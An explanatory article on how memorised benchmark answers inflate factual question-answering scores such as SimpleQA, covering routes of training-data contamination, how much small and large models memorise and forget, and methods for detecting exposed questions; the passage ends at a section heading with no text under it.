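# Memorised Benchmark Answers in Factual Question-Answering Scores: How to Detect Them, Correct for Them and Compare Small and Large Models

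## What a factual question-answering score measures

A factual question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of short questions with reference answers. Evaluators give the questions to a language model, count the correct answers, and use the total to estimate the model's knowledge of the world. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in most current models. During training, a computer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the predictions. The model learns facts as well as grammar in this way. For example, a model trained on hundreds of pages about France will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without having been given a list of capitals.

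In closed-book answering, a model answers from what its parameters store, without a search engine or other tool. The facts it can produce this way are its parametric knowledge, which a closed-book score is supposed to measure. But benchmark authors publish their questions on the web, which also supplies the training text, so a model may have learned an answer from the benchmark itself.

### How SimpleQA works

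Much of the work on this problem uses SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how it was made in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. An annotator wrote a question and an answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The question had to have one indisputable answer (so "which city", never just "where"), the answer could not change with time, and someone working at the end of 2023 had to be able to find it. The annotator then looked at four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let slightly easier questions through and gave the benchmark some ability to distinguish between small models.

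A second annotator answered each question without access to the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two annotators disagreed, or if their sources all came from the same website. One of the remaining questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and its answer is Michio Sugeno. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people's names. Wikipedia is among the sources for roughly 3,500 of the questions.

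As a check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions. After reviewing the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the questions were faulty. One asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it appeared there in both 2014 and 2015. A well-informed model can lose the point on such a question, while a model that learned the reference answer from the benchmark gains it.

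A model that scores 40% can answer 40% of a set of obscure questions that annotators kept because some OpenAI model had already failed on them. Because of this selection, the score does not measure what share of all facts the model knows.

Another language model does the marking. It receives the reference answer and the model's answer and returns one of three grades:

- Correct: the answer contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
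- Incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. If the reference answer is one footballer, naming that player and adding that a teammate may have scored too counts as incorrect.
- Not attempted: the answer does not give the reference answer in full and does not contradict it either. "I don't know" falls here.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two.

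Three numbers summarise the grades. Suppose an invented model faces 1,000 questions, answers 300 correctly and 300 incorrectly, and declines the other 400. Its accuracy is 300/1,000, or 30%. Its accuracy given attempted, which ignores the questions it declined, is 300/600, or 50%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × 0.30 × 0.50 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375, or 37.5%.

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average (40% here) is, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering a few questions perfectly and declining the rest.

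All three numbers depend on both a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess. If C is the number of correct answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of questions, the F-score is 2C/(N + A). One more guess with probability q of being right adds q to the expected value of C and 1 to A, so it raises the expected F-score whenever q is greater than half the current F-score. For the invented model, that threshold is 18.75%. If it guessed on all 400 declined questions and got 10% of them right, its accuracy would rise from 30% to 34% and its F-score would fall from 37.5% to 34%, with no change in its knowledge. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest an alternative that subtracts p points for each wrong answer. At p = 9, a model gets a positive total only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct.

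Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 13 models on a cleaned, 1,000-question version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-4o attempted 97.0%. GPT-4o had the higher accuracy, at 34.4% against 19.2%, but Claude Opus 4 had the higher accuracy given attempted, at 54.1% against 35.5%. Neither measure shows which model stores more facts, because nobody knows how Claude Opus 4 would have done on the questions it declined.

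One remedy is to tell models to guess. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently and reports plain accuracy. According to the notes on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given no added instruction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI tried nine wordings on 12 models, and on 27 August 2026 it began adding an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test." Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the older scores. When a model attempts nearly every question, its accuracy, accuracy given attempted and F-score are almost the same.

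### Known questions and memorised questions

The second complication, which is harder than guessing, is that every correct closed-book answer comes from memory unless the model guessed or inferred it. A model that learned the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award from an encyclopedia has memorised the name, so calling an answer "memorised" doesn't identify a flaw in the score unless the word is defined more narrowly.

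A question is *known* if the model answers it correctly closed-book, wherever the answer came from. It is *exposed* if the model's training data contained the question together with its answer, in any wording. It is *memorised* if the model answers it correctly because of that exposure. The known questions therefore include all the memorised ones and many that the model answers correctly for other reasons.

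A question counts as memorised only if the model needed exposure to the benchmark to answer it correctly. Sugeno's name may appear in the model's training text both in an encyclopedia and in a copy of the benchmark. If the encyclopedia alone would have been enough, the question does not count as memorised. The definition therefore compares the model with a hypothetical version trained on the same text without the benchmark's questions and answers. *Inflation* is the reported score minus the score that this version would have had.

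Suppose 80 of the invented model's 1,000 questions are exposed and it answers 60 of those correctly. Suppose also that it would have got 25 of the 60 right from ordinary text, and that exposure did not stop it from answering any question correctly. Then 35 questions are memorised, accuracy without exposure would have been 26.5%, and inflation is 3.5 percentage points. The F-score would have been 33.1% instead of 37.5% if the model had answered those 35 questions wrongly, or 33.9% if it had declined them. An evaluator with a list of exposed questions can observe the 60 directly but has to estimate the 25, and most of the difficulty in correcting scores comes from that estimate.

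The source of a fact matters because the benchmark's 4,326 facts stand in for a much larger number of the same kind, say a million. A model that learns 100 more of the answers from ordinary text has probably learned many other facts too. A model that learns from the benchmark file that Sugeno won the award has added a true fact to its parametric knowledge, but 100 answers learned this way add only 100 facts. The score rises by 2.3 points in both cases, and an evaluator who projects that rise onto the million would credit the model with about 23,000 new facts.

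The same reasoning applies to a practice that the definition of exposure misses. A developer could leave out the benchmark's questions but train extra heavily on the web pages that the benchmark cites as sources. No question would be exposed, strictly speaking, but the score would no longer represent the wider body of facts, because the model would know the cited pages unusually well.

### Three routes to one correct answer

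The grader marks a model correct if it answers "Michio Sugeno" to the question about the 2010 award, however it got the answer. One model might have learned it during training from an encyclopedia page listing the winners. Another might have learned it during training from the benchmark's answer key or a page that reproduced the key. (The paper that introduced SimpleQA prints this question and its answer as an example, so a developer who removed the dataset from the training data but kept the paper would still have exposed the model to the answer.) A third might be a search agent, a language model that issues web queries and reads pages before it answers, and might have found the list of winners during the test.

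Only further questions would reveal the differences. The model that read the encyclopedia page might be able to name the winners for 2009 and 2011, which were on the same page. The answer key doesn't help with either. The search agent can look both up, but would fail on all three years with its tools switched off.

Which routes deserve credit depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Source of the answer | Test of parametric knowledge | Test of search skill | Test of whether a product gives users right answers |
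|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia page, during training | Credit | No credit: the model had the answer before it searched | Credit |
| Benchmark's answer key, during training | No credit: the result does not carry over to other facts | No credit, for both reasons | No credit: users will ask other questions |
| Web search, during the test | Excluded by switching tools off | Credit, unless the page found is a copy of the benchmark | Credit, with the same exception |

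The encyclopedia row causes confusion most often. A closed-book test should reward knowledge from ordinary training text, but that knowledge spoils a test of search skill, because an agent that already knows the answer can run a search it doesn't need and still get the point. Removing every question a model can answer closed-book is therefore a sensible way to judge search, but applying the same filter to a closed-book score would remove the questions that show what the model knows.

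Some newer benchmarks deliberately try to test facts that models probably saw in training. In FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of a suite from Google, every answer must appear in Wikipedia because developers widely use it for training (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). A wrong answer is then more likely to reflect a failure to retain or recall a fact than a fact missing from the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also draws on Wikipedia, but it generates new questions at each evaluation, so there is no fixed list of answers for a model to have learned.

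The FACTS suite has a separate set of questions for models equipped with a search tool, and results on the two sets differ sharply. Cheng and colleagues report closed-book accuracy of 55.8% for GPT-5 and 16.0% for the smaller GPT-5 mini, a gap of almost 40 points. On the search questions, the two models scored 77.7% and 67.9%. Because the questions differ, the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the value of search, but a model's rank on one set is a poor guide to its rank on the other. The problem is starker with SimpleQA Verified, where Haas and colleagues found near-perfect performance once they enabled tools. They recommend the benchmark for parametric knowledge only.

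### Closed-book scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers and evaluators now mostly report SimpleQA Verified instead of the original SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues' scores for the smallest commercial models date from September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) published scores for its own Gemini models that December. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two sizes of one model family and competing models. Epoch AI lists a score for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026.

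| Model | Closed-book accuracy on SimpleQA Verified (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1 | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 |
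| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9 | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53 | Epoch AI, 2026 |

Small gaps in this table are weak evidence of a difference in accuracy. With n questions and true accuracy a, chance gives a score a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, that is 1.6 points, so a 95% interval reaches about 3 points either way. The 0.9-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is well within that interval. Using the full 4,326 questions of the original would halve the interval. Rows from different sources also differ in prompt and settings.

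The gap between small and large models is far too big to be noise. DeepSeek's pair gives the cleanest comparison, because one developer built and tested both. Even the smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models. Each uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one piece of text. The two are nearly level on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, at 86.2% and 87.5%, but they are 24 points apart on SimpleQA Verified. The developers say in *DeepSeek-V4* that they expected this, since more parameters let a model retain more knowledge from training.

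The smallest GPT models score lower partly because they decline to answer more often. In tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano each declined well over half the questions, while GPT-5 declined about 5%. GPT-5 Mini answered 17.3% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the figures were 42.8% and 53.8%, a much narrower gap. Some of that narrowing is misleading, because a model that declines when unsure attempts an easier set of questions.

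Scores also depend on a model's settings. For DeepSeek's pair, the reasoning setting changes scores about half as much as model size does. The DeepSeek figures in the table come from the highest reasoning setting, in which a model writes out long intermediate text before it answers. With reasoning switched off, V4-Pro drops from 57.9% to 45.0% and V4-Flash from 34.1% to 23.1%. Roughly 130 of the 1,000 questions therefore count as known for V4-Pro at one setting and unknown at the other. A list of known questions applies only to one model with one prompt and reasoning budget, so an evaluator who builds such a list should hold all of these fixed.

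Scores for the newest models are harder to find. Google DeepMind's published results table for Gemini 4 doesn't include either version of SimpleQA. The highest SimpleQA Verified score that Epoch AI has recorded is 94%, on questions that have been public since 2024. A score that high could reflect very wide knowledge, exposure, or some of each. Epoch AI has publicly doubted at least one result. It suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated (the field's usual word for exposed) on this benchmark.

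## How benchmark answers enter training, and how much a small model can store

A model can learn benchmark answers even if its developer did not intend to cheat. Developers repeat the web pages they rate highest, have other models rephrase them, and add large files of questions and answers. Benchmark answers can enter the training data at each of these stages, and the stage affects how often an answer appears in training and how much other text follows it.

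### Routes of exposure

Benchmark answers enter training most simply when somebody posts the benchmark file or quotes from it and a crawler collects the page. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, describe how developers have looked for such copies. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI searched the training text for runs of words that also occur in benchmark questions, and used the matches to separate contaminated questions from clean ones. Meta used the same approach for Llama 3 and estimated that exposure might have added up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's overall results, but later researchers have disputed this conclusion.

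A model can train on a single web copy of a text several times, because developers repeat the text they value. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list every source used to train their model, Soofi S, with the number of passes over each. In the first phase of training, they made five passes over an English Wikipedia collection and mostly two or three over the better tiers of web text.

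Rewording multiplies copies further. Soofi S's training data also included 692 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of questions and answers that a model had generated from web pages, and a synthetic dataset that expands 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles into nearly 80 million samples, about 1,360 per article. If a page that reproduces benchmark questions got into a pipeline like this, the output would include reworded test questions that a search for exact copies would miss. Some developers also start from benchmarks on purpose. Droste and colleagues point to paraphrased benchmark training data in Olmo 3 and to synthetic data seeded from benchmarks in Nemotron 3. Many benchmarks come with separate training questions, which are legitimate to use, but there is a risk of including the test questions by mistake.

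Reinforcement learning on test questions would teach a model the answers without showing them to it. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader compares each with the reference answer, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, and a model can be rewarded only for an answer that it sometimes produces by itself. If it gives the correct answer, Michio Sugeno, in one attempt out of ten, training can push that towards ten out of ten, but training cannot reinforce a name that the model never produces. The gains would therefore fall mostly on questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time. These questions count as exposed because the reference answers shaped the parameters, although a search of the training text would find only the questions, not the answers.

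Small models can also inherit answers from a larger "teacher" model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on datasets including GPTeacher, a set of instructions and answers generated by GPT-4. A student model trained on such text learns the teacher's answers, whether the teacher learned them from an encyclopedia or from an answer key. Even if the student's developer keeps every copy of the benchmark out of the training data, the student can still be exposed to its answers if the data include the teacher's replies to the benchmark's questions. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that agreement on wrong answers to rare questions distinguishes models with a common training history from independently trained ones. This agreement does not show whether their common ancestor had seen a benchmark.

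### Ten passes over reworded GPQA questions

Soofi S is also the best-documented recent case of reworded test items entering training data. A publicly funded German consortium built the model, which has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion for each token. Its training mix included QA-base, which was supposed to hold paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. Shortly after the release, outsiders found that the dataset also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, including the hardest and most widely reported subset, GPQA Diamond.

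The developers confirmed the finding in July 2026 and traced it to a file label. GPQA has no training questions. Its authors published the whole test set as a single file, which the hosting site, Hugging Face, labels "train" by default. The script that assembled QA-base chose files by label, so it included the test set. An audit found that the same mistake had let in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and two other benchmarks, though the developers had not reported scores on those three.

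QA-base made up about 0.05% of the mix in the annealing phase, the late stage of training in which developers lower the learning rate and concentrate on their best text. The recipe specified ten passes over the English version and ten over the German one. The phase used slightly more text than the mix contained, so the model trained on each reworded item slightly more than ten times in each language.

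Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during this phase, which is 22 more correct answers out of 198. Part of the rise may reflect general improvement rather than inflation, because the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad exam. Inflation was about 2 points if clean training would have added 9 points on GPQA Diamond too, or 11 if it would have added none. The developers cannot say which is closer because nobody trained a version without the GPQA items.

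Whatever the true figure, memorisation was far from complete, since the model still got 112 of the 198 questions wrong after all those passes. The score climbed smoothly, with no jump when the reworded items entered the mix. Droste and colleagues say this is why their routine monitoring missed the problem.

They removed the GPQA results, recomputed the averages for all the models they had compared, and issued a corrected dataset. They now check each file against a list of approved training sets and screen the final mix for word overlap with their test suite. The approved list is more useful against paraphrases, because they may share few exact word sequences with the original.

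### How many parameters an answer key needs

Even a small model has ample room to store a benchmark's answers. In information theory, picking one of M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits. Li's example is a founding year between 1500 and 2025, which has about 500 possibilities, or about 9 bits. A full date in the same range has about 190,000 possibilities, or 17.5 bits, and a name from a list of a million candidates takes about 20 bits. Since dates and people's names make up more than half of SimpleQA's answers, 20 bits is a reasonable round figure per answer.

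Two groups have estimated how much a language model can store per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact about 1,000 times, and nearer 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They trained on random strings until the amount stored stopped growing, so their figure is an upper limit rather than the amount stored after a fixed number of exposures.

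For the whole of SimpleQA, the sum is short:

4,326 answers × 20 bits = 86,520 bits

86,520 bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter ≈ 43,000 parameters

That is 0.004% of a model with one billion parameters. Storing the answers takes about 24,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 87,000 at 1 bit.

The calculation leaves out the storage needed to recognise each question. A model must link "Michio Sugeno" to the 2010 Rosenblatt Award rather than the 2009 one. Telling 4,326 questions apart takes only about 12 bits each, but the model must also distinguish them from anything else people might ask and recognise them when they are slightly reworded. Even at a generous 1,000 bits for each question and answer, the total is 4.3 million bits, or 2.2 million parameters, which is only 0.2% of the one-billion-parameter model.

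Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising everything in Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A small model cannot hold all of that, and Li finds that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with model size. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total parameter count predicts this accuracy better than the active count. An answer key is so much smaller than Wikidata that a model's size hardly limits whether it could store one.

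Capacity estimates describe how much a model can hold after seeing each fact many times. In a real training run, a few thousand benchmark items share the model's parameters with trillions of other tokens, so the estimates cannot be used to tell whether the model will store the answers. Experiments are needed to find out how many times a model must see an item to store it.

### What repetition does

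Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch and deliberately inserted test questions into the training text, which otherwise consisted of educational web pages. The models used the GPT-3 design in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and split the rest into groups. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of training and inserted the others verbatim at random positions, with each question appearing 4, 12, 32 (36 in their description of the method) or 144 times. Every group had the same mix of benchmarks, so the score on the unseen group shows roughly how well the model would have done on the others without exposure. The difference between an exposed group's score and the unseen group's score is the inflation on the exposed questions.

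The next table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla ratio, after the 2022 model whose developers recommended it.

| Parameters | Unseen questions (%) | Seen 4 times (%) | Seen 12 times (%) | Seen 32 times (%) | Seen 144 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
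| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

With four exposures, the smallest model gains 6 points and the largest almost 16. With 144 exposures, the smallest gains 54 points and the largest 43, and all four models score within about a point of one another. A model with 124 million parameters can therefore memorise thousands of test questions nearly perfectly, which is consistent with the capacity arithmetic, but it needs more repetition than a larger model.

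Very little text is needed to produce these effects. Inserting 10,000 questions once into the 774-million-parameter model's training data adds about half a million tokens to 15.5 billion, or 0.003%. Bordt and colleagues suggest, based on the gain at four exposures, that a single exposure at this ratio could raise the score by as much as 3 points.

Their models only had to rank the listed options, so a small increase in the right option's probability can be enough to put it first. SimpleQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, so the same number of exposures would probably add fewer points. A later experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, gives some idea of how hard it is to produce the answer. They added texts about invented entities to the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability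 the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they appeared. After training, the model correctly answered 25% of the factual questions about these entities.

Memorisation also varies a lot between items, which averages don't show. Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 9,723 medical questions and answers, gave it the first 100 characters of each, and counted how many words of the original it reproduced without a mistake. By the tenth pass it could continue some items for more than ten words, even though its average fit to the data was still poor. After a moderate number of passes, a model may therefore have memorised some of a benchmark's questions but not most of them.

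### What later training undoes

Modern models train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, and the extra text weakens the effect of having seen test questions. When Bordt and colleagues showed the 124-million-parameter model test questions 12 times, its score on them was inflated by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio, but they could no longer detect any inflation at 15 times the ratio.

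The replication by Bordt and Pawelczyk also suggests that more training reduces the gain from seeing benchmark questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla ratio, with benchmark questions spread through the run. Four exposures added about 1 point and 144 added 19, whereas the similarly sized model in the table gained 16 and 43 points. The two experiments also differ in training text and model design, but the additional training is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

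To see how fast the effect fades, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the test questions into one early stretch of a long training run. Every level of repetition still raised accuracy after a further 20 tokens per parameter. After 100 tokens of clean text per parameter, accuracy was the same on exposed and unseen questions, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. Part of the effect remained when the researchers cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

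They then took a partly trained copy of a larger model, OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), and inserted four benchmarks into its training data, four times each. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. The difference was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two. OLMo-1B forgot along almost the same curve, but the 7B model, with 5.9 times as many parameters, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much.

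Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ before adding the new update. An update made at step s therefore survives to step t with weight

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ)

With a learning rate γ of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, only about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In tests by Bordt and colleagues, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. They applied the formula to large models and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because they inferred them from the training settings and did not measure forgetting in the finished models, and because early text can still influence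 what a model learns later.

The same formula suggests why late exposure is more durable. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so updates made then hardly decay. Soofi S was trained at a learning rate of 0.00001 for its last 62,590 annealing steps. With λ = 0.1, weight decay over those steps would shrink an earlier update by only about 6%. The training mix also still included the reworded GPQA questions, so the model had no period without them in which to forget them. Fine-tuning sets and reinforcement learning come even later.

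The effect of benchmark questions depends on how they are spread through training as well as how late they appear. Bordt and colleagues compared questions by their average position in training. Those bunched near the beginning had the least effect, as expected, but those spread evenly through the run had more effect than those bunched near the end. A benchmark copied onto many web pages would be spread through training in much the same way.

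### Rare and repeated exposure

Rare, accidental exposure tends to raise large models' scores more than small models', because large models learn more from each encounter and take longer to forget it. Developers often train several sizes on the same text, so the small models get more tokens per parameter and forget more. When Bordt and colleagues trained every size on the same 7 billion tokens, four exposures added 5 points for the model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion.

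A few exposures can widen the gap between a small and a large model, whereas heavy repetition narrows it, because every model approaches a perfect score and the one with the lowest score without exposure has the most to gain. Suppose that, without exposure, a small model would score 10% on a factual benchmark and a large one 50%. In the table above, four exposures let the smallest model answer about 10% of the questions it would otherwise have missed, and the largest about 32%. At those rates, the two hypothetical models would score 19% and 66%, widening the gap from 40 points to 47. With 144 exposures, the rates are 94% and 90%, so both would score about 95% and the gap would almost disappear. Questions without listed options would need more repetition to reach the same point.

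## Testing whether a model has seen the questions

An exposure test looks for evidence that a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data. The tests an evaluator can run depend on their access to the model and its training data. Developers can search their own training data, and so can anyone else if the data are public. With a downloaded model, an evaluator can measure the probability the model assigns to any piece of text. With most commercial models, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies. A positive result from any of these tests shows at most that a question was in the training data, not that the model memorised it.

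### Searching the training data

The usual search breaks each benchmark question into short pieces and looks for them in the training text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index that makes such searches practical on 46 terabytes of web text. They take every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word and calculate

η = strings that occur at least once in the corpus ÷ all strings in the question

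They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if 80% or more, and suspicious in between. Of the 24 benchmarks they checked, 12 had more than trivial overlap with the text, and the contamination rate reached 40% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Most contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

Xu and colleagues search for questions because a short answer doesn't identify a benchmark item. "Michio Sugeno", for example, appears on many pages unrelated to SimpleQA. But SimpleQA's questions are short too. "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has 53 characters, so only one 50-character string fits, and η can only be 0% or 100%. The string ends after the first two digits of the year, so a page asking the same question about 2009 would count as a match, but a copy of the question that began "Who won" would not. For questions like this, it is better to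 search for the whole question and check that the reference answer follows it. Finding both shows that the question was exposed, more directly than any other test does.

Reworded copies need a different kind of search. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a two-part check by the developers of a family of compact models. They searched the pretraining text for five-word sequences from benchmark questions, giving more weight to rare words. They then searched the fine-tuning data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. They counted a match only if the training item asked for the same thing as the benchmark question.

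*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for training text that has the same meaning as a test item. According to the project's web page, *soft contamination*, Olmo 3's training corpus contained semantic duplicates of 76% of the test questions in CodeForces and every question in MBPP, both of which are coding benchmarks.

With factual questions, searching by meaning, as an embedding search does, can flag text that states the same fact but didn't come from the benchmark. For example, an encyclopedia sentence stating that Sugeno received the 2010 award means much the same as the SimpleQA question and answer together, so the search would probably flag it. But a closed-book test should give credit for learning from that sentence. The evaluator therefore has to read the matches and keep only those that derive from the benchmark.

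When the training data are secret, researchers can check whether the questions are on the web instead. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) sends each multiple-choice question and its answer to a search engine, and a language model then judges whether the results contain the item itself, not just the underlying fact. People had searched for 229 of the questions by hand on four search engines, and the best automated combination, Google with GPT-5, agreed with them 71% of the time. Of the questions it flagged, 86% were online (its precision). Its reported F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, implies that it found only about 56% of the questions that were online (its recall). With another search tool, Tavily, agreement was 58%, only slightly better than the 54% achieved by calling every question contaminated.

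In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web with Tavily for 513 questions from MMLU. They flagged a question if the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. Given Tavily's record, the true share online could well be higher. The figures for single subjects are rough because each is based on nine questions. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, is six out of nine.

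If a benchmark question appears on the web, a crawler could have collected it, but the developer may have filtered out the page it was on, or someone may have posted the page after training ended.

### Measuring how probable the text is

Training on a text makes that text more probable to the model, so likelihood tests look for text that a model finds suspiciously easy to predict. Min-K% Prob, the best known, considers only the tokens that the model finds hardest. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, and a familiar one contains fewer. If S is the set of the K% least likely tokens and m is the number of tokens in S, then

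Min-K% score = (1/m) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over S

Suppose a question has ten tokens and K is 20, so S contains two of them. If their probabilities are 2% and 5%, the score is the average of ln 0.02 and ln 0.05, which is −3.45. If exposure had raised the probabilities to 30% and 40%, the score would be −1.06. Scores nearer zero suggest exposure, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which a question counts as seen. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula but reverses this rule, treating questions that score above the threshold as unseen, so anyone copying the method from it should check the direction.

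These tests are unreliable for single texts. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran several of them on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and known training data. In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. Duan and colleagues give two reasons: the models see most texts only a few times among a huge number of others, and unseen text often overlaps heavily with something in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a lightly reworded training text keeps the information but no longer matches the original string.

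Such tests are even less reliable for short factual questions. The least likely tokens in the Rosenblatt question are probably parts of the award's name and the year. A model that was trained on text about the award will assign "Rosenblatt" a high probability after "IEEE Frank", whether or not it has seen SimpleQA. Measuring the probability of the answer instead doesn't help, because a model that learned the fact from an encyclopedia should also assign "Michio Sugeno" a high probability.

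Averaging over a whole benchmark gives a stronger signal. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called CoDeC, which measures the average log-probability of a benchmark item with and without another item from the same benchmark in front of it. The extra item usually raises this probability if the benchmark is new to the model, because it shows the style and subject, but it adds little and may disrupt recall if the model has memorised the benchmark. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose probability falls when the extra item is added.

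Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models on datasets that were in the models' training data and on datasets that appeared too late to be included. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9% and Min-K% Prob reached 78.5%. A hundred items were enough for a stable score.

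They treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign but not as proof, because training on similar questions also raises it. When they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. Training a model on thousands of trivia questions written in SimpleQA's style could presumably raise its score in the same way, without showing it any SimpleQA questions. When a benchmark's items have little in common, the extra item acts as random noise, and scores near 50% are uninformative. SimpleQA covers many unrelated subjects, so it is safest to compare several models on it and look for one whose score is far from the others'. Even then, the test doesn't identify which questions the model has seen.

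### Question order and watermarks

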